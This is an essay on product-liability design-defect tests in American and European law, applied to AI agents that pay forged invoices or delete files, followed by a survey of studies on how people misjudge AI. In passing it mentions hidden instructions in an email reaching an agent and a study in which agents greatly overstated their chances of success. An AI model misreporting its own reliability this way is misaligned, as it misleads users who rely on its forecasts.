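In *Heaton v. Ford Motor Co* (1967), Heaton's own expert thought the truck's wheel was not defective, so Heaton argued that the failure itself proved a defect, since drivers do not expect a rock to break a truck's wheel. Justice Goodwin's opinion upheld a nonsuit. Goodwin accepted that a failure can prove a defect when it happens in conditions that the average person has experienced. But few people have hit a large rock at speed, and the record contained no evidence from which jurors could learn what to expect when somebody does.

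Goodwin reasoned that jurors in a negligence case decide how somebody should have behaved. Under the expectations test, the courts have already decided that a product should be as strong as ordinary consumers expect, so jurors only have to decide the factual question of what consumers do expect. Jurors with neither experience nor evidence to answer it would be giving their own opinion of how strong a wheel ought to be, without knowing what a stronger one would cost. Heaton also pointed to Ford's advertising for its "rugged" trucks. Goodwin replied that a general impression of durability does not help a customer predict when a wheel will break.

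Justice O'Connell dissented. A buyer can reasonably expect a wheel to survive hitting a one-inch rock, he argued, but not a two-foot rock at seventy miles an hour. He thought jurors could draw the line between such cases by asking which hazards the maker should have foreseen, much as they decide what counts as careful driving. He also wondered what evidence Goodwin wanted. He did not think experts were the right people to say what ordinary consumers expect, and he thought calling ordinary consumers as witnesses would be no better.

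Oregon's court gave a partial answer in *Storey v. Exhaust Specialties* (1970). The plaintiff had offered tests to show that the car's aluminium wheels were weaker than standard steel ones. The trial judge excluded the comparison as improper, but the higher court thought it relevant and treated it as an attempt to supply the evidence that *Heaton* required. That makes sense if drivers expect a new kind of wheel to be about as strong as the kind they know.

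Forged invoices vary in how hard they are to detect, much as rocks on a road vary in size. Most people would expect an AI agent to refuse a bill from a company its user had never dealt with, and hardly anyone would expect it to spot a perfect copy of a real supplier's bill. For the forgeries in between, a court that followed *Heaton* would want evidence of what users expect, and *Storey* suggests comparing the agent with the method people relied on to pay their bills before.

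Nevada's Supreme Court takes a broader view of what jurors can judge. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Trejo* (2017), which is unrelated to the California ibuprofen case of the same year, Ford argued that no consumer has expectations about the strength-to-weight ratio of a vehicle's roof. According to Clune, the court answered that experts could explain the risks to jurors. Jurors could then weigh that testimony alongside the maker's instructions, warnings and advertising to decide whether the roof protected people less well than a reasonable consumer would expect.

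A plaintiff without an expert may still lose. Masterman and Viscusi describe a 2010 case in which the plaintiff claimed that a vehicle rolled over too easily. A federal judge in Illinois ruled for Ford before trial because the plaintiff had no expert to discuss the vehicle's design.

### What an informed consumer would conclude

Connecticut changed what the imaginary consumer is assumed to know. In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co.* (1997), vibrating hand tools had permanently damaged the nerves and blood vessels in workers' hands. The toolmakers asked the state's Supreme Court to adopt the risk-utility test from a draft of the Third Restatement. The court refused because requiring every plaintiff to prove a feasible alternative design would defeat some valid claims. But it conceded that consumers may know too little about a complex product to have informed expectations of it.

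The court therefore created a "modified" consumer expectations test. Jurors weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, using factors much like Wade's, and then ask whether a reasonable consumer would consider the design unreasonably dangerous. Evidence of a safer alternative helps the plaintiff but is not required. The court kept the ordinary test for accidents so bizarre that jurors need no expert, describing them with the California line about the dockboard.

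After *Potter*, lawyers were unsure when each test applied, and the court had to decide in a smoker's lawsuit. Barbara Izzarelli began smoking Salem cigarettes at about twelve and smoked two or three packs a day until doctors diagnosed her with cancer of the larynx at 36. She sued the manufacturer, R.J. Reynolds. According to Justice McDonald's opinion in *Barbara A. Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (2016), jurors could have found that the company added ammonia compounds that turned the nicotine into a more addictive form, and that it cut the nicotine each cigarette delivered, so that smokers needed more cigarettes, and inhaled more tar, to satisfy the craving. A federal jury found for Izzarelli. After a 42 per cent reduction for her share of the responsibility, the judge awarded her nearly $8 million in compensation, plus punitive damages.

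The company relied on the expectations test in its defence. Comment i to section 402A lists "good tobacco" beside good butter as a product that is not unreasonably dangerous, and the company argued that people had known since at least the 1960s that cigarettes are addictive and cause cancer. McDonald agreed that no jury could reasonably find that a cigarette fails smokers' minimum expectations by causing cancer. He therefore chose the modified test, because the ordinary one would protect even a maker that had made a known danger worse. He also quoted a warning that if all of an industry's products were shoddy, its customers would learn to expect shoddiness, and the industry would set its own standard. He made the modified test the state's main one.

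The company had also argued that the modified test applied only to complex products. McDonald rejected that limit, partly because a cigarette can be classified as complex or simple. A Salem cigarette has hundreds of ingredients, but it is also just a device for delivering nicotine. AI agents would be equally hard to classify, since the model inside is extremely complex but the user only types a request.

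Under McDonald's approach, the user could win in the version of the invoice story where everybody knows agents fall for forgeries and a cheap check would have stopped this one. Jurors would treat her knowledge of the danger as one factor among several, and it would not defeat her claim.

General Motors asked California's court to abolish the expectations test, while R.J. Reynolds wanted Connecticut's court to apply only that test. Open Casebook notes that plaintiffs and defendants each favor different tests in different cases, because a product may pass one test and fail the other.

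In a later cigarette case, Connecticut's court conceded that its labels for the tests were unhelpful and renamed the modified test "risk-utility". It added that a product fails the ordinary expectations test if it breaks a safety regulation or does not match the seller's express representations, however useful it may be. Oregon has a similar pair of tests but is stricter about treating consumer expectations as the standard, and it considers the balance of risk and utility only as evidence of what consumers expect. In *Purdy v. Deere & Co.* (2021), a mower case, an Oregon appeal court reversed a judgment because the jury instructions had presented that balance as a separate ground for finding a defect.

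### Leaving the choice to the plaintiff

In *Tincher*, the case about lightning and the gas pipe, Chief Justice Castille kept section 402A and gave plaintiffs in Pennsylvania two ways to prove a defect. A plaintiff can show that ordinary consumers could not have known of the danger and would not accept it. Or she can show that a reasonable person would think the probability and seriousness of the harm outweighed the cost of precautions, which is close to Hand's formula. Castille wanted plaintiffs to be able to fit their arguments to the facts, and did not want the definition of a defect to depend on one kind of evidence.

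This is roughly California's rule from *Barker*, before *Soule* restricted it. States that allow the choice differ over who must prove what. Tennessee declined to follow *Barker* in making the maker justify its design, while Hawaii confirmed in 1989 that the burden shifts to the maker. The choice matters less where courts admit the same evidence under both tests. Washington's Supreme Court said in 1989 that it might be unreasonable for a consumer to expect a product to depart from regulatory standards, even if doing so would make it safer.

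In Illinois, both sides can argue the case however they like, but once either presents evidence on the risk-utility test, the judge instructs the jury only on that test. A maker can presumably avoid the expectations test by having its own engineer give such evidence.

### Risk-utility alone

Georgia's Supreme Court gave its reasons for a single test in *Banks v. ICI Americas, Inc.* (1994). The court said that a manufacturer does not insure the public against every injury its product could cause, and that at some point making a product safer is not worth the cost. It considered alternative designs "integral" to that judgment, because a manufacturer can hardly justify a dangerous design when a safer one would have worked. South Carolina also requires both risk-utility analysis and an alternative design, and Clune cites *Branham v. Ford Motor Co.* (2010) for its rule.

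Injured people sometimes do better under the risk-utility test. In *Price v. BIC Corp.* (1997), a lighter had burned a three-year-old in New Hampshire. Small children have no expectations about lighters, so the state's precedents required courts to consider the danger as the parents would see it. Parents know that lighters burn, so the expectations test would have ended the claim even if a safer lighter were cheap. The court sent the case back so that the lighter's risk could be weighed against its utility.

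Florida's Supreme Court rejected the Third Restatement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corp.* (2015), finding it contrary to the state's precedents and to the reasons for adopting strict liability. In *Cavanaugh v. Stryker Corp.* (2020), an intermediate appeals court in Florida applied risk-utility to a medical device because ordinary consumers do not buy such devices and have no expectations of them. Clune groups Florida with California because of that ruling, which she describes as overruling *Aubin*. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one, so it is probably safer to read *Cavanaugh* as an exception for products that consumers never choose.

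### One jury and one Bronco

Nancy Denny's jury applied both tests to her Ford Bronco II because New York law allowed her to bring both strict liability and warranty claims. For the strict liability claim, the judge told the jurors to weigh the vehicle's risks against its usefulness and cost, compare it with the available alternatives, and decide whether a reasonable person who knew all this would have kept it off the market. For the warranty claim, they had to decide only whether the vehicle was reasonably fit for its ordinary purpose.

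Denny's evidence showed that small utility vehicles roll over significantly more often than ordinary cars, and that the Bronco II was especially unstable because it was narrow and had a high centre of gravity. Ford answered that the same features let it cross rough country. Ford's engineer said he would not recommend the vehicle to someone who mainly wanted a passenger car. But in a marketing manual, Ford recommended presenting the Bronco II as suitable for commuting and city driving, and predicted that its four-wheel drive would appeal to women worried about driving their children through snow and ice. Denny and her spouse had chosen it because four-wheel drive seemed safer, and had no interest in driving it off-road.

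Judge Titone, writing for the majority in *Denny v. Ford Motor Co*, held that a rational jury could reach both findings on this evidence. Under the risk-utility test, the vehicle's usefulness on rough ground counts in favour of the design, even if the buyer never leaves the pavement. It does not count under warranty law, because Ford had sold the vehicle for daily driving. The dissent argued that a vehicle cannot be defective for its ordinary purpose and yet reasonably safe for all foreseeable purposes, since those include the ordinary one. That argument would hold if both tests measured only safety, but the risk-utility test allows a benefit to one group of buyers to make up for a danger to another.

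Titone called the circumstances unusual and expected the difference to have little effect in most cases. It may matter more often for AI agents. A developer could sell the same general-purpose agent to programmers, who want it to change thousands of files without asking, and to households that want it to pay the gas bill. If the freedom that suits programmers caused losses for households, the developer could defend it as Ford defended the Bronco's height. But if a court applied warranty law to software, the developer's advertisements to households would count against it, as the marketing manual did against Ford.

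### Vague expectations and expensive experts

James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the Third Restatement, think juries should not decide design cases by consumer expectations at all. In articles that Clune quotes, they call the test "so vague as to be lawless". They ask whether the ordinary consumer dislikes risk or enjoys it, and whether she would accept a safer product that was uglier, more expensive or harder to repair. Without legal answers to these questions, jurors can reach almost any verdict.

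Henderson and Twerski's most worrying example is a case in which experts testify that the plaintiff's alternative design would not have prevented her injury. They argue that under *Barker*, jurors could ignore that testimony and find by intuition that the product had failed consumers' expectations. If the plaintiff has to prove an alternative design, jurors have something definite to compare with the product. They also think the requirement makes liability fair, because a maker with no better option could not have avoided the injury.

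Clune replies that jurors weigh unfamiliar expert evidence all the time, in patent, corruption and negligence cases. By her account, every state that uses the expectations test welcomes such evidence, and only California limits what a jury may hear under it. She also cites research finding that juries award about as much as judges do and tend to be more sceptical of injured plaintiffs than of companies. This is a good answer to the charge that jurors are biased, but not to the charge that the test is vague, because careful and impartial jurors may still not know how much safety the ordinary consumer is supposed to want.

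Clune relies on *Heaton* to answer that objection, because it treats expectations as facts that evidence can establish. But she also defends the Connecticut approach, whose reasonable consumer knows the risks and alternatives as well as an expert does. Clune admits that this consumer may not exist, so it is hard to see what evidence could establish the consumer's expectations. Jurors who ask what such a consumer would accept are probably deciding how safe the product should have been, which Goodwin said they must not do. Clune grants that her reasonable consumer "sounds dangerously close" to the reasonable person of negligence law, but says the difference is whether jurors take the buyer's point of view or the maker's. That difference mattered to Denny, who had no use for a vehicle that could climb over logs. But when buyers all want much the same thing from a product, a fully informed buyer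 and a reasonable maker would seem to weigh the same considerations.

Clune's argument about cost is stronger. A plaintiff who must produce an alternative design needs an expert before she reaches a jury, an obstacle of the kind that strict liability was meant to remove. Clune cites an estimate that the expert can add more than $25,000 to the cost of a case, so lawyers who are paid from the damages will turn down smaller claims. Twerski found that plaintiffs in expectations states almost always offer an alternative design anyway, which might suggest that requiring one changes little. Clune answers that they may offer one because they fear dismissal, and that many people who could not afford an expert may have abandoned their cases.

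Her defence of jurors weakens this argument somewhat. If jurors need experts to tell them what to expect of a complex product, the expectations test saves plaintiffs the cost of an expert mainly in simple cases. The user in the invoice case would probably need an expert under either test, to try the agent on other forgeries and compare it with a more cautious version. A rule like California's, which makes the developer justify its design, would help that user more than the choice of test.

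## What safety are people entitled to expect under European law?

Under European law, a product must be as safe as people are entitled to expect. A judge, usually sitting without a jury, decides what level of safety that is and can set it above or below what people actually expect. American courts that rely on consumers' actual expectations have had trouble when consumers expect too little, as smokers may, or have no definite expectation, as when drivers are asked how far a wheel should move in a crash.

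The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) gave member states a common rule of strict liability for defective products, which they had to write into their own law. Under Article 6, a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect". The article requires judges to consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, the use that could reasonably be expected and the time when the product went into circulation. A product is not defective merely because somebody later sells a better one. The same definition covers manufacturing defects, such as a missing screw, and dangerous designs, while the Third Restatement has a separate standard for each.

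The English judge Hickinbottom (2016), in *Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd*, explained that "entitled" refers to an entitlement in law, so neither the injured person's expectations nor the public's set the standard. He used the defendant's lawyer's example of a surgeon who warns a patient that a spinal operation carries a 1 per cent risk of paralysis. The patient does not expect to end up paralysed, but is not entitled to expect that it won't happen. The distinction resolves a concern raised in the California ibuprofen case, that every injury is unexpected and so would prove a defect. Equally, if everyone expected AI agents to fall for forged invoices, a judge could still decide that people were entitled to better. Evidence of what people actually expect of AI therefore could not settle a case.

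However, the definition gives judges little guidance. Hickinbottom quotes law professor Jane Stapleton's complaint that it is circular, because a definition of "defect" is supposed to determine what people are entitled to expect. A 2003 report for the European Commission considered a more precise definition, but its authors understood that this might restrict judges and thought case law would fill the gap. Thirteen years later, Hickinbottom found that no such case law had developed.

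### Infected blood

The High Court gave the reading most generous to injured people in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), which concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since March 1988. Nobody could have prevented most of the infections at the time, because scientists either had not yet discovered the virus or had no test for it. Doctors knew that transfusions carried a risk of hepatitis, but they seldom told patients. The blood authorities, which had to supply hospitals, argued that the public was entitled to expect all reasonable precautions, not perfectly clean blood.

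Justice Burton disagreed. In the High Court case *A vs National Blood Authority* (2001), he held that a judge must ignore whether the producer could have avoided the danger and what precautions would have cost. He reasoned that a patient may assume somebody tests the blood, but she expects the blood to be safe. He also thought that the directive was meant to spare injured people from proving fault, and that any inquiry into precautions would bring fault back. He had just heard some twenty days of evidence about what the authorities should have done, and he considered this an inquiry into fault even though their lawyers had carefully avoided the language of negligence.

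Burton distinguished "standard" products, which are as the maker intended, from "non-standard" ones. He classed an infected bag of blood as non-standard because it differed from the clean bags. The authorities argued that all the bags were alike because any of them might have been infected. Burton called this "a very philosophical approach" and compared the infected bag to the one tyre in a million that has a weak spot in its rubber. He would let a judge compare a standard product's safety and price with those of similar products on the market, but not ask whether the maker could have matched them.

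Burton's answer about the tyre does not carry over easily to AI agents. The weak tyre is physically different from the others, but an agent that pays a forged invoice may be identical to every other copy. If so, it is a standard product, and Burton conceded that standard products would be harder to judge by his method.

Burton's ruling that a judge could not take precautions into account may also have mattered less to the result than it seems. In case he was wrong, he considered the precautions anyway and found that the authorities could have made the blood materially safer from March 1988. On those findings, the blood was defective even if precautions were relevant.

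### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive, a producer is not liable if it proves that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. Member states could leave it out of their national law, as Finland and Luxembourg did.

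The Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice for wording the defence too generously, and lost (*Case C-300/95*, 1997). The ruling still made the defence hard to use. As Burton recounts, a producer cannot rely on its own ignorance or on usual industry practice, because the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, as long as that knowledge is accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the court, thought it would be unfair, for example, to expect a European manufacturer to know of research by an academic in Manchuria that appears only in a local Chinese-language journal.

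The blood authorities argued that they qualified for the defence because they could not have discovered which bags were infected. The High Court held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so once people know that some blood carries hepatitis, a producer supplies it at its own risk. An Amsterdam court had reached a different result in a 1999 case about HIV. It held that the public was entitled to expect blood free of the virus, even though the estimated risk was one in a million and no available test would have detected the virus. But it excused the supplier under the defence.

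On Burton's reading, the defence would rarely help AI developers. They already know that agents misread instructions and fall for forgeries, even though they cannot predict which request will go wrong. A developer could rely on the defence for a new kind of failure, but only until somebody published an account of it.

### Airbags, hips and the cost of a safer design

German law seemed at first to exclude costs as well. Burton quotes a 1990 German handbook's conclusion that cost-benefit analysis has no part in deciding whether a product is defective. But in 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered costs in a case about side airbags that had inflated when a car ran over rough ground. The court asked whether a safer design had been technically possible when the car went on sale, and whether the maker could reasonably have been expected to adopt it, given its cost and its effect on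 the product's usefulness. This test is close to the American requirement of a reasonable alternative design.

English law moved the same way with *Wilkes*. Anthony Wilkes received an artificial hip in January 2007. Three years later, the steel stem anchoring it in his thigh bone broke at the neck while he was walking. The neck had a fine thread to spread the stress on a ceramic head, which might otherwise crack. Wilkes had a metal head and did not need the thread. His engineering expert said that the maker could have eliminated the risk of the stem breaking at the neck.

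Hickinbottom rejected most of Burton's method. He reasoned that no effective medicine or implant is free of risk, so a judge must consider how it helps patients when deciding how safe it should be. The ease of avoiding a risk could matter, as could cost, since nobody would call an ordinary car defective for lacking bulletproof glass. He considered the division into standard and non-standard products unnecessary and potentially dangerous. He also pointed to a 2002 case about scalds from McDonald's drinks, in which the judge said he was following Burton but in effect weighed the risk of scalding against the public's wish to buy hot tea and coffee.

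Hickinbottom thought a regulator's approval could be powerful evidence that a product was safe enough, though it was not a complete defence. The maker had tested stems of this type for ten million cycles under loads of up to 3.3 kilonewtons, while the British standard required five million cycles at 2.3 kilonewtons. It had sold nearly 133,000 stems in the range and received 26 complaints of fractures, or about one for every 5,000 sold. New Law Journal's *Consumer protection* (2017) reports that Wilkes lost because he had not shown that his stem was defective.

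In *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*, a later case about the same company's hips, Andrews (2018) had to decide how often a hip may fail. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018), the company introduced its Pinnacle system in the UK in 2002 and let surgeons choose the joint's materials. The patients who sued had a metal-on-metal version. The British Orthopaedic Association (2018) explains that, on the evidence, surgeons had to replace 10 to 14 per cent of the existing generation of hips within ten years. The court held that the public was entitled to expect the new hip to do no worse over its first ten years than the product it would replace. According to Mondaq's *England Wales High Court judgment in metal on metal hip group litigation*, the patients could not prove that the new hip's risk of failure was materially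 greater, and they lost.

Andrews defined the entitlement in a way that can be tested with statistics. Under that approach, a judge could compare an AI agent's error rate with that of earlier agents or of the bookkeepers it replaces. The weakness, which Justice McDonald described in the Connecticut cigarette case, is that a new product need not be very safe to compare well with shoddy ones.

### A whole line of pacemakers

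Statistics can also count against a product that has not yet failed. In 2005 the German importer of Boston Scientific's pacemakers told doctors that a seal might gradually degrade, draining the battery early, according to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). The importer recommended that they consider replacing the devices. Health insurers wanted the company to pay for the operations, but the first patients' pacemakers had been destroyed before anyone tested them, according to Courthouse News.

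The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that patients who depend on a pacemaker are entitled to a particularly high level of safety because they are so vulnerable. It also ruled that if a model has a potential defect, a court may treat every device of that model as defective. A&L Goodbody's *European Court ruling extends liability of manufacturers for defective medical devices* adds that the manufacturer must pay for a replacement if one is needed to restore the safety people are entitled to expect.

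The ruling suits software because every copy of an AI agent has the same faults. If one version of an agent erased files unusually often, a user who lost files that way would not have to identify a fault in her own copy. She would still have to show that the version's failure rate was too high, and the tolerable rate for a pacemaker is a poor guide to the tolerable rate for a filing assistant.

### Software under the new directive

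The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which has replaced the 1985 directive, keeps the word "entitled" and lists software as a product. American courts have not yet settled whether AI agents are products. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention AI systems by name and treat their developers as manufacturers, whether the software runs on the user's own machine or in the cloud (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

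The directive allows compensation only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work. The user whose agent deleted her old photographs could therefore bring a claim, although she would have no material loss if she could restore them from a back-up for free. The user whose agent paid a forged invoice probably could not, because the recitals exclude pure economic loss. They also exclude breaches of privacy, so a developer would not be liable under this directive just because its agent forwarded private emails to a stranger. Users might have claims for these excluded harms under other laws.

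Under Article 7, a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. The article lists nine circumstances for judges to consider. The table gives an example of how each might apply to an agent that handles a household's files and bills.

| Circumstance in Article 7 | Example for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Presentation and characteristics, including design and instructions | Help pages that promise a confirmation before every deletion |
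| Reasonably foreseeable use | Users who approve requests without reading them |
| Any ability to learn or acquire new features after release | An agent that stops asking because its user has always agreed |
| Foreseeable effects of other products used with it | An email program that passes on a message with hidden instructions |
| The time of release, or the time when the product left the maker's control | An agent that its developer still updates |
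| Safety requirements, including those for cybersecurity | Legal rules on protection against intruders |
| Recalls and other safety interventions | A developer's decision to switch off deletion after complaints |
| The needs of the intended users | An agent sold to people who cannot see the screen |
| Failure of a product meant to prevent damage | A back-up agent that saves nothing |

The list does not include benefits, the cost of precautions or the availability of a safer design. But judges must consider "all circumstances", as under the 1985 directive, so the article does not clearly favour Burton or Hickinbottom.

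According to the recitals, a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice that agents sometimes make mistakes would not be enough. They also treat the behaviour of people who are not concentrating as part of foreseeable use. If a criminal exploits a weakness that makes an agent less safe than people are entitled to expect, the criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability, although the user's own negligence may. For products that learn, the recitals state that a manufacturer whose design allows "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

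### Proving a defect in an AI system

Claimants still have to prove a defect, but the European Union has made this easier. Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes, much like the one in Justice Traynor's 1944 case. An agent that erased a disk when asked to rename a file would surely qualify too.

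For less obvious failures, Article 10 presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and add that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. They help claimants less than California's rule in *Barker* because, according to the recitals, they are meant to avoid reversing the burden of proof.

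The presumptions are more useful when the two sides disagree about what happened inside the agent than when they disagree about how safe it should have been. Suppose both sides accept that an agent deletes the wrong file once in every 100,000 requests. Even if the developer disclosed all its code and test results, the judge would still have to decide whether people are entitled to expect a lower rate.

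### A defence that lasts as long as the updates

The new directive keeps the development risk defence but changes the period it covers. A developer may have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the product was within its control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. Article 11 leaves some doubt because it refers to the time of release "or" the period of control, but the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control. If only the period of control counts, a developer that runs an agent on its own servers could not rely on what scientists knew at launch.

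A developer also cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after release if the cause was within its control and was either an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. An old version does not become defective just because a better one is released.

States that already deny producers the development risk defence may continue to do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Any state may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if it can show that doing so is proportionate and in the public interest. A government could use that power to make AI developers pay for harm caused by unknown dangers.

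The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covered only products released before that date, so neither covered products released on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed the gap. Agents released earlier remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification counts as a new release. Under the recitals, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification.

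The new rules do not apply in Great Britain. Under its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the first directive into British law, a product is still defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether it covers an agent that people use over the internet. The Law Commission of England and Wales took on a review of the Act in 2025, partly because it long predates modern software and AI.

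### Does "entitled" bring in risk-utility under another name?

As early as 1988, the British judge Lord Griffiths and two co-authors predicted that English judges would not openly adopt the American risk-utility test but would do something similar when they applied the directive. Stapleton thought the directive would rarely be stricter than negligence. Burton mentioned both views in his 2001 High Court judgment and believed that he had "confounded her pessimism", but *Wilkes* suggests that this was premature.

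Even Burton did not exclude benefits altogether. He ruled that a product's usefulness was irrelevant except to whether the public, if fully informed, "does and ought to accept the risk". This exception is large, because nobody can decide whether people ought to accept a risk without knowing what they get in return. His fully informed public also resembles the informed consumer of the Connecticut cases.

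Burton did exclude the cost and difficulty of precautions, which can change the result. Suppose an agent misreads an ordinary request and deletes a user's family photographs, and the only way to prevent such errors is to have a person check every deletion, at great expense. Under Burton's approach, the developer would be liable unless people knew of the risk and accepted it. Hickinbottom would let the judge consider the cost of the checks and how much less useful they would make the agent, so the developer might well win.

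So the word "entitled" allows either approach. It avoids the best-known faults of the American expectations test by letting the judge choose the level of safety. The judge can require more safety than a resigned public expects, and can set a level where the public has no expectation at all. In disputes over design, the German court and the later English courts have mostly chosen the level by weighing risks and benefits or by looking at comparable products. Judges will probably do the same with AI agents, except when the failure is as obvious as an exploding bottle. That would be close to the division California reached in *Soule*.

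The recital about "unexpected behaviour" is the best argument against this prediction. Read literally, it would make developers pay whenever an agent did something harmful that nobody had foreseen, however useful the agent was and however costly the precautions. But recitals only help to interpret the articles, and Article 7 still requires a defect. National judges will have to decide how much weight to give the recital, and they can refer the question to the Court of Justice. *Wilkes* and *Gee* will not bind the national judges or the Court.

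## How accurate are people's expectations of AI, and can developers change them?

A European judge can decide what safety people are entitled to expect, but an American court that uses the expectations test may need evidence of what people do expect. Justice Goodwin had no such evidence in the Oregon case about the truck wheel. Economists and computer scientists have begun to collect it for AI by testing people's predictions of what AI systems will do. People tend to expect an AI system to act as a person would, and they are often wrong.

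### Guessing what an AI system will choose

For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) recruited 300 people in the United States and gave them nine small decisions with real money at stake, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a busy user facing such decisions, and earned a bonus whenever a prediction came within 10 per cent of the model's average choice. On every decision, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's.

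Subjects' predictions also resembled their own choices, so those who bet more tended to expect the AI to bet more. Subjects with more experience of AI were no more accurate, although the average subject used it only about two days a week. In September 2025, another 300 people predicted what other people would choose. Their predictions resembled their own choices about as closely but were much more accurate, presumably because other people are more like them than the AI is.

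These experiments were about tokens, not safety, but jurors may reason the same way. A juror imagining what ordinary users expect of a bill-paying agent may just think about how she pays her own bills. If she always phones a supplier whose bank details have changed, she will conclude that people expect the agent to check too, while a less careful juror will conclude that they don't.

He and colleagues put the two mistakes into a formula. Let a be the choice that suits a particular user best, ā the average of such choices across all users, and b the gap between ā and what the AI chooses. The AI then chooses ā + b, but the user expects it to choose

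ρa + (1 − ρ)ā + rb

Both ρ and r lie between 0 and 1. A larger ρ means she assumes more that the AI shares her tastes, and a smaller r means she notices less of the AI's bias. Someone with accurate expectations would have ρ = 0 and r = 1.

Under the formula, improving an AI can leave a user worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all users want the same thing, so that only r matters, and that a user notices half of the AI's error. If she decided without studying the matter, she would typically miss the best choice by 10 units. If the AI misses by 22, she thinks it misses by 11 and doesn't use it. Once the developer improves it to miss by 18, she thinks it misses by 9, so whenever studying the matter herself would be too much trouble, she lets the AI decide and misses by 18 instead of about 10.

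### Strange mistakes and uneven skills

People's expectations of AI are inaccurate partly because of how they generalise from its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 standard test tasks. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody did. When people did revise their estimates, they did so in fairly predictable ways that could mislead them.

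Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler, single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but a user who concludes from its successes that it is good at mathematics will also give it single-variable problems, and will get more wrong answers than if she had used the first model only for arithmetic. In their data, people became overconfident about the largest models when mistakes had serious consequences. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

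*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested the assumption that problems that are hard for people are also hard for AI. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 per cent of the study's 414 school mathematics problems correctly, against 67 per cent for people, and it was no less accurate on the problems that people found hardest. The 911 subjects who predicted its answers still gave it a lower chance of success on problems that people find hard. Difficulty lowered their estimates about half as much as it lowered those of 222 other subjects, who predicted how a person would do. The leading models now do school mathematics well, so this particular mismatch is out of date, but people may continue to judge AI by what is difficult for humans.

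Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat and an answer about brands of baby food are equally useless, but the second is much stranger. Offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 49 per cent of parents who had seen understandable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen strange ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strangeness of a mistake was a poor guide to how often the chatbot made one.

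A jury could draw the same conclusion. An agent that pays one electricity bill forty times looks hopeless, even if it loses less money over a year than a clerk would. Juries applying the expectations test are therefore likely to be harsh on strange errors and lenient on familiar ones, regardless of how much money each loses. That has some merit, because users can't guard against a mistake that would never occur to them. But a developer that wanted to satisfy such juries might try to make its agent's mistakes look more human instead of making them rarer.

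Many users of agents are also beginners. First-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) generally didn't know what to expect when they sent an agent a prompt, and some hesitated because they feared it would do far too much. They were still charitable towards the agents, even when tasks failed. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people overrated AI systems, except when an early failure led them to underrate the system.

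A beginner can't get a reliable forecast by asking the agent, either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents estimate their own chances of completing tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted success 77 per cent of the time.

### Asking first

People can have firm views about what an agent should do even when they are wrong about what it will do. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send email, edit files and run commands on the user's computer. On five-point scales, the students' trust fell furthest (to 3.10) and their wish for the agent to ask first was strongest (4.65) when it had to write and send an email to a professor. They worried less about having it check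 which version of an assignment to hand in, a task with higher stakes but an answer they could verify. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people most want control over actions that others will see and that nobody can undo. Students also regretted letting the agent act without showing them a preview, even when they thought it had done the job well.

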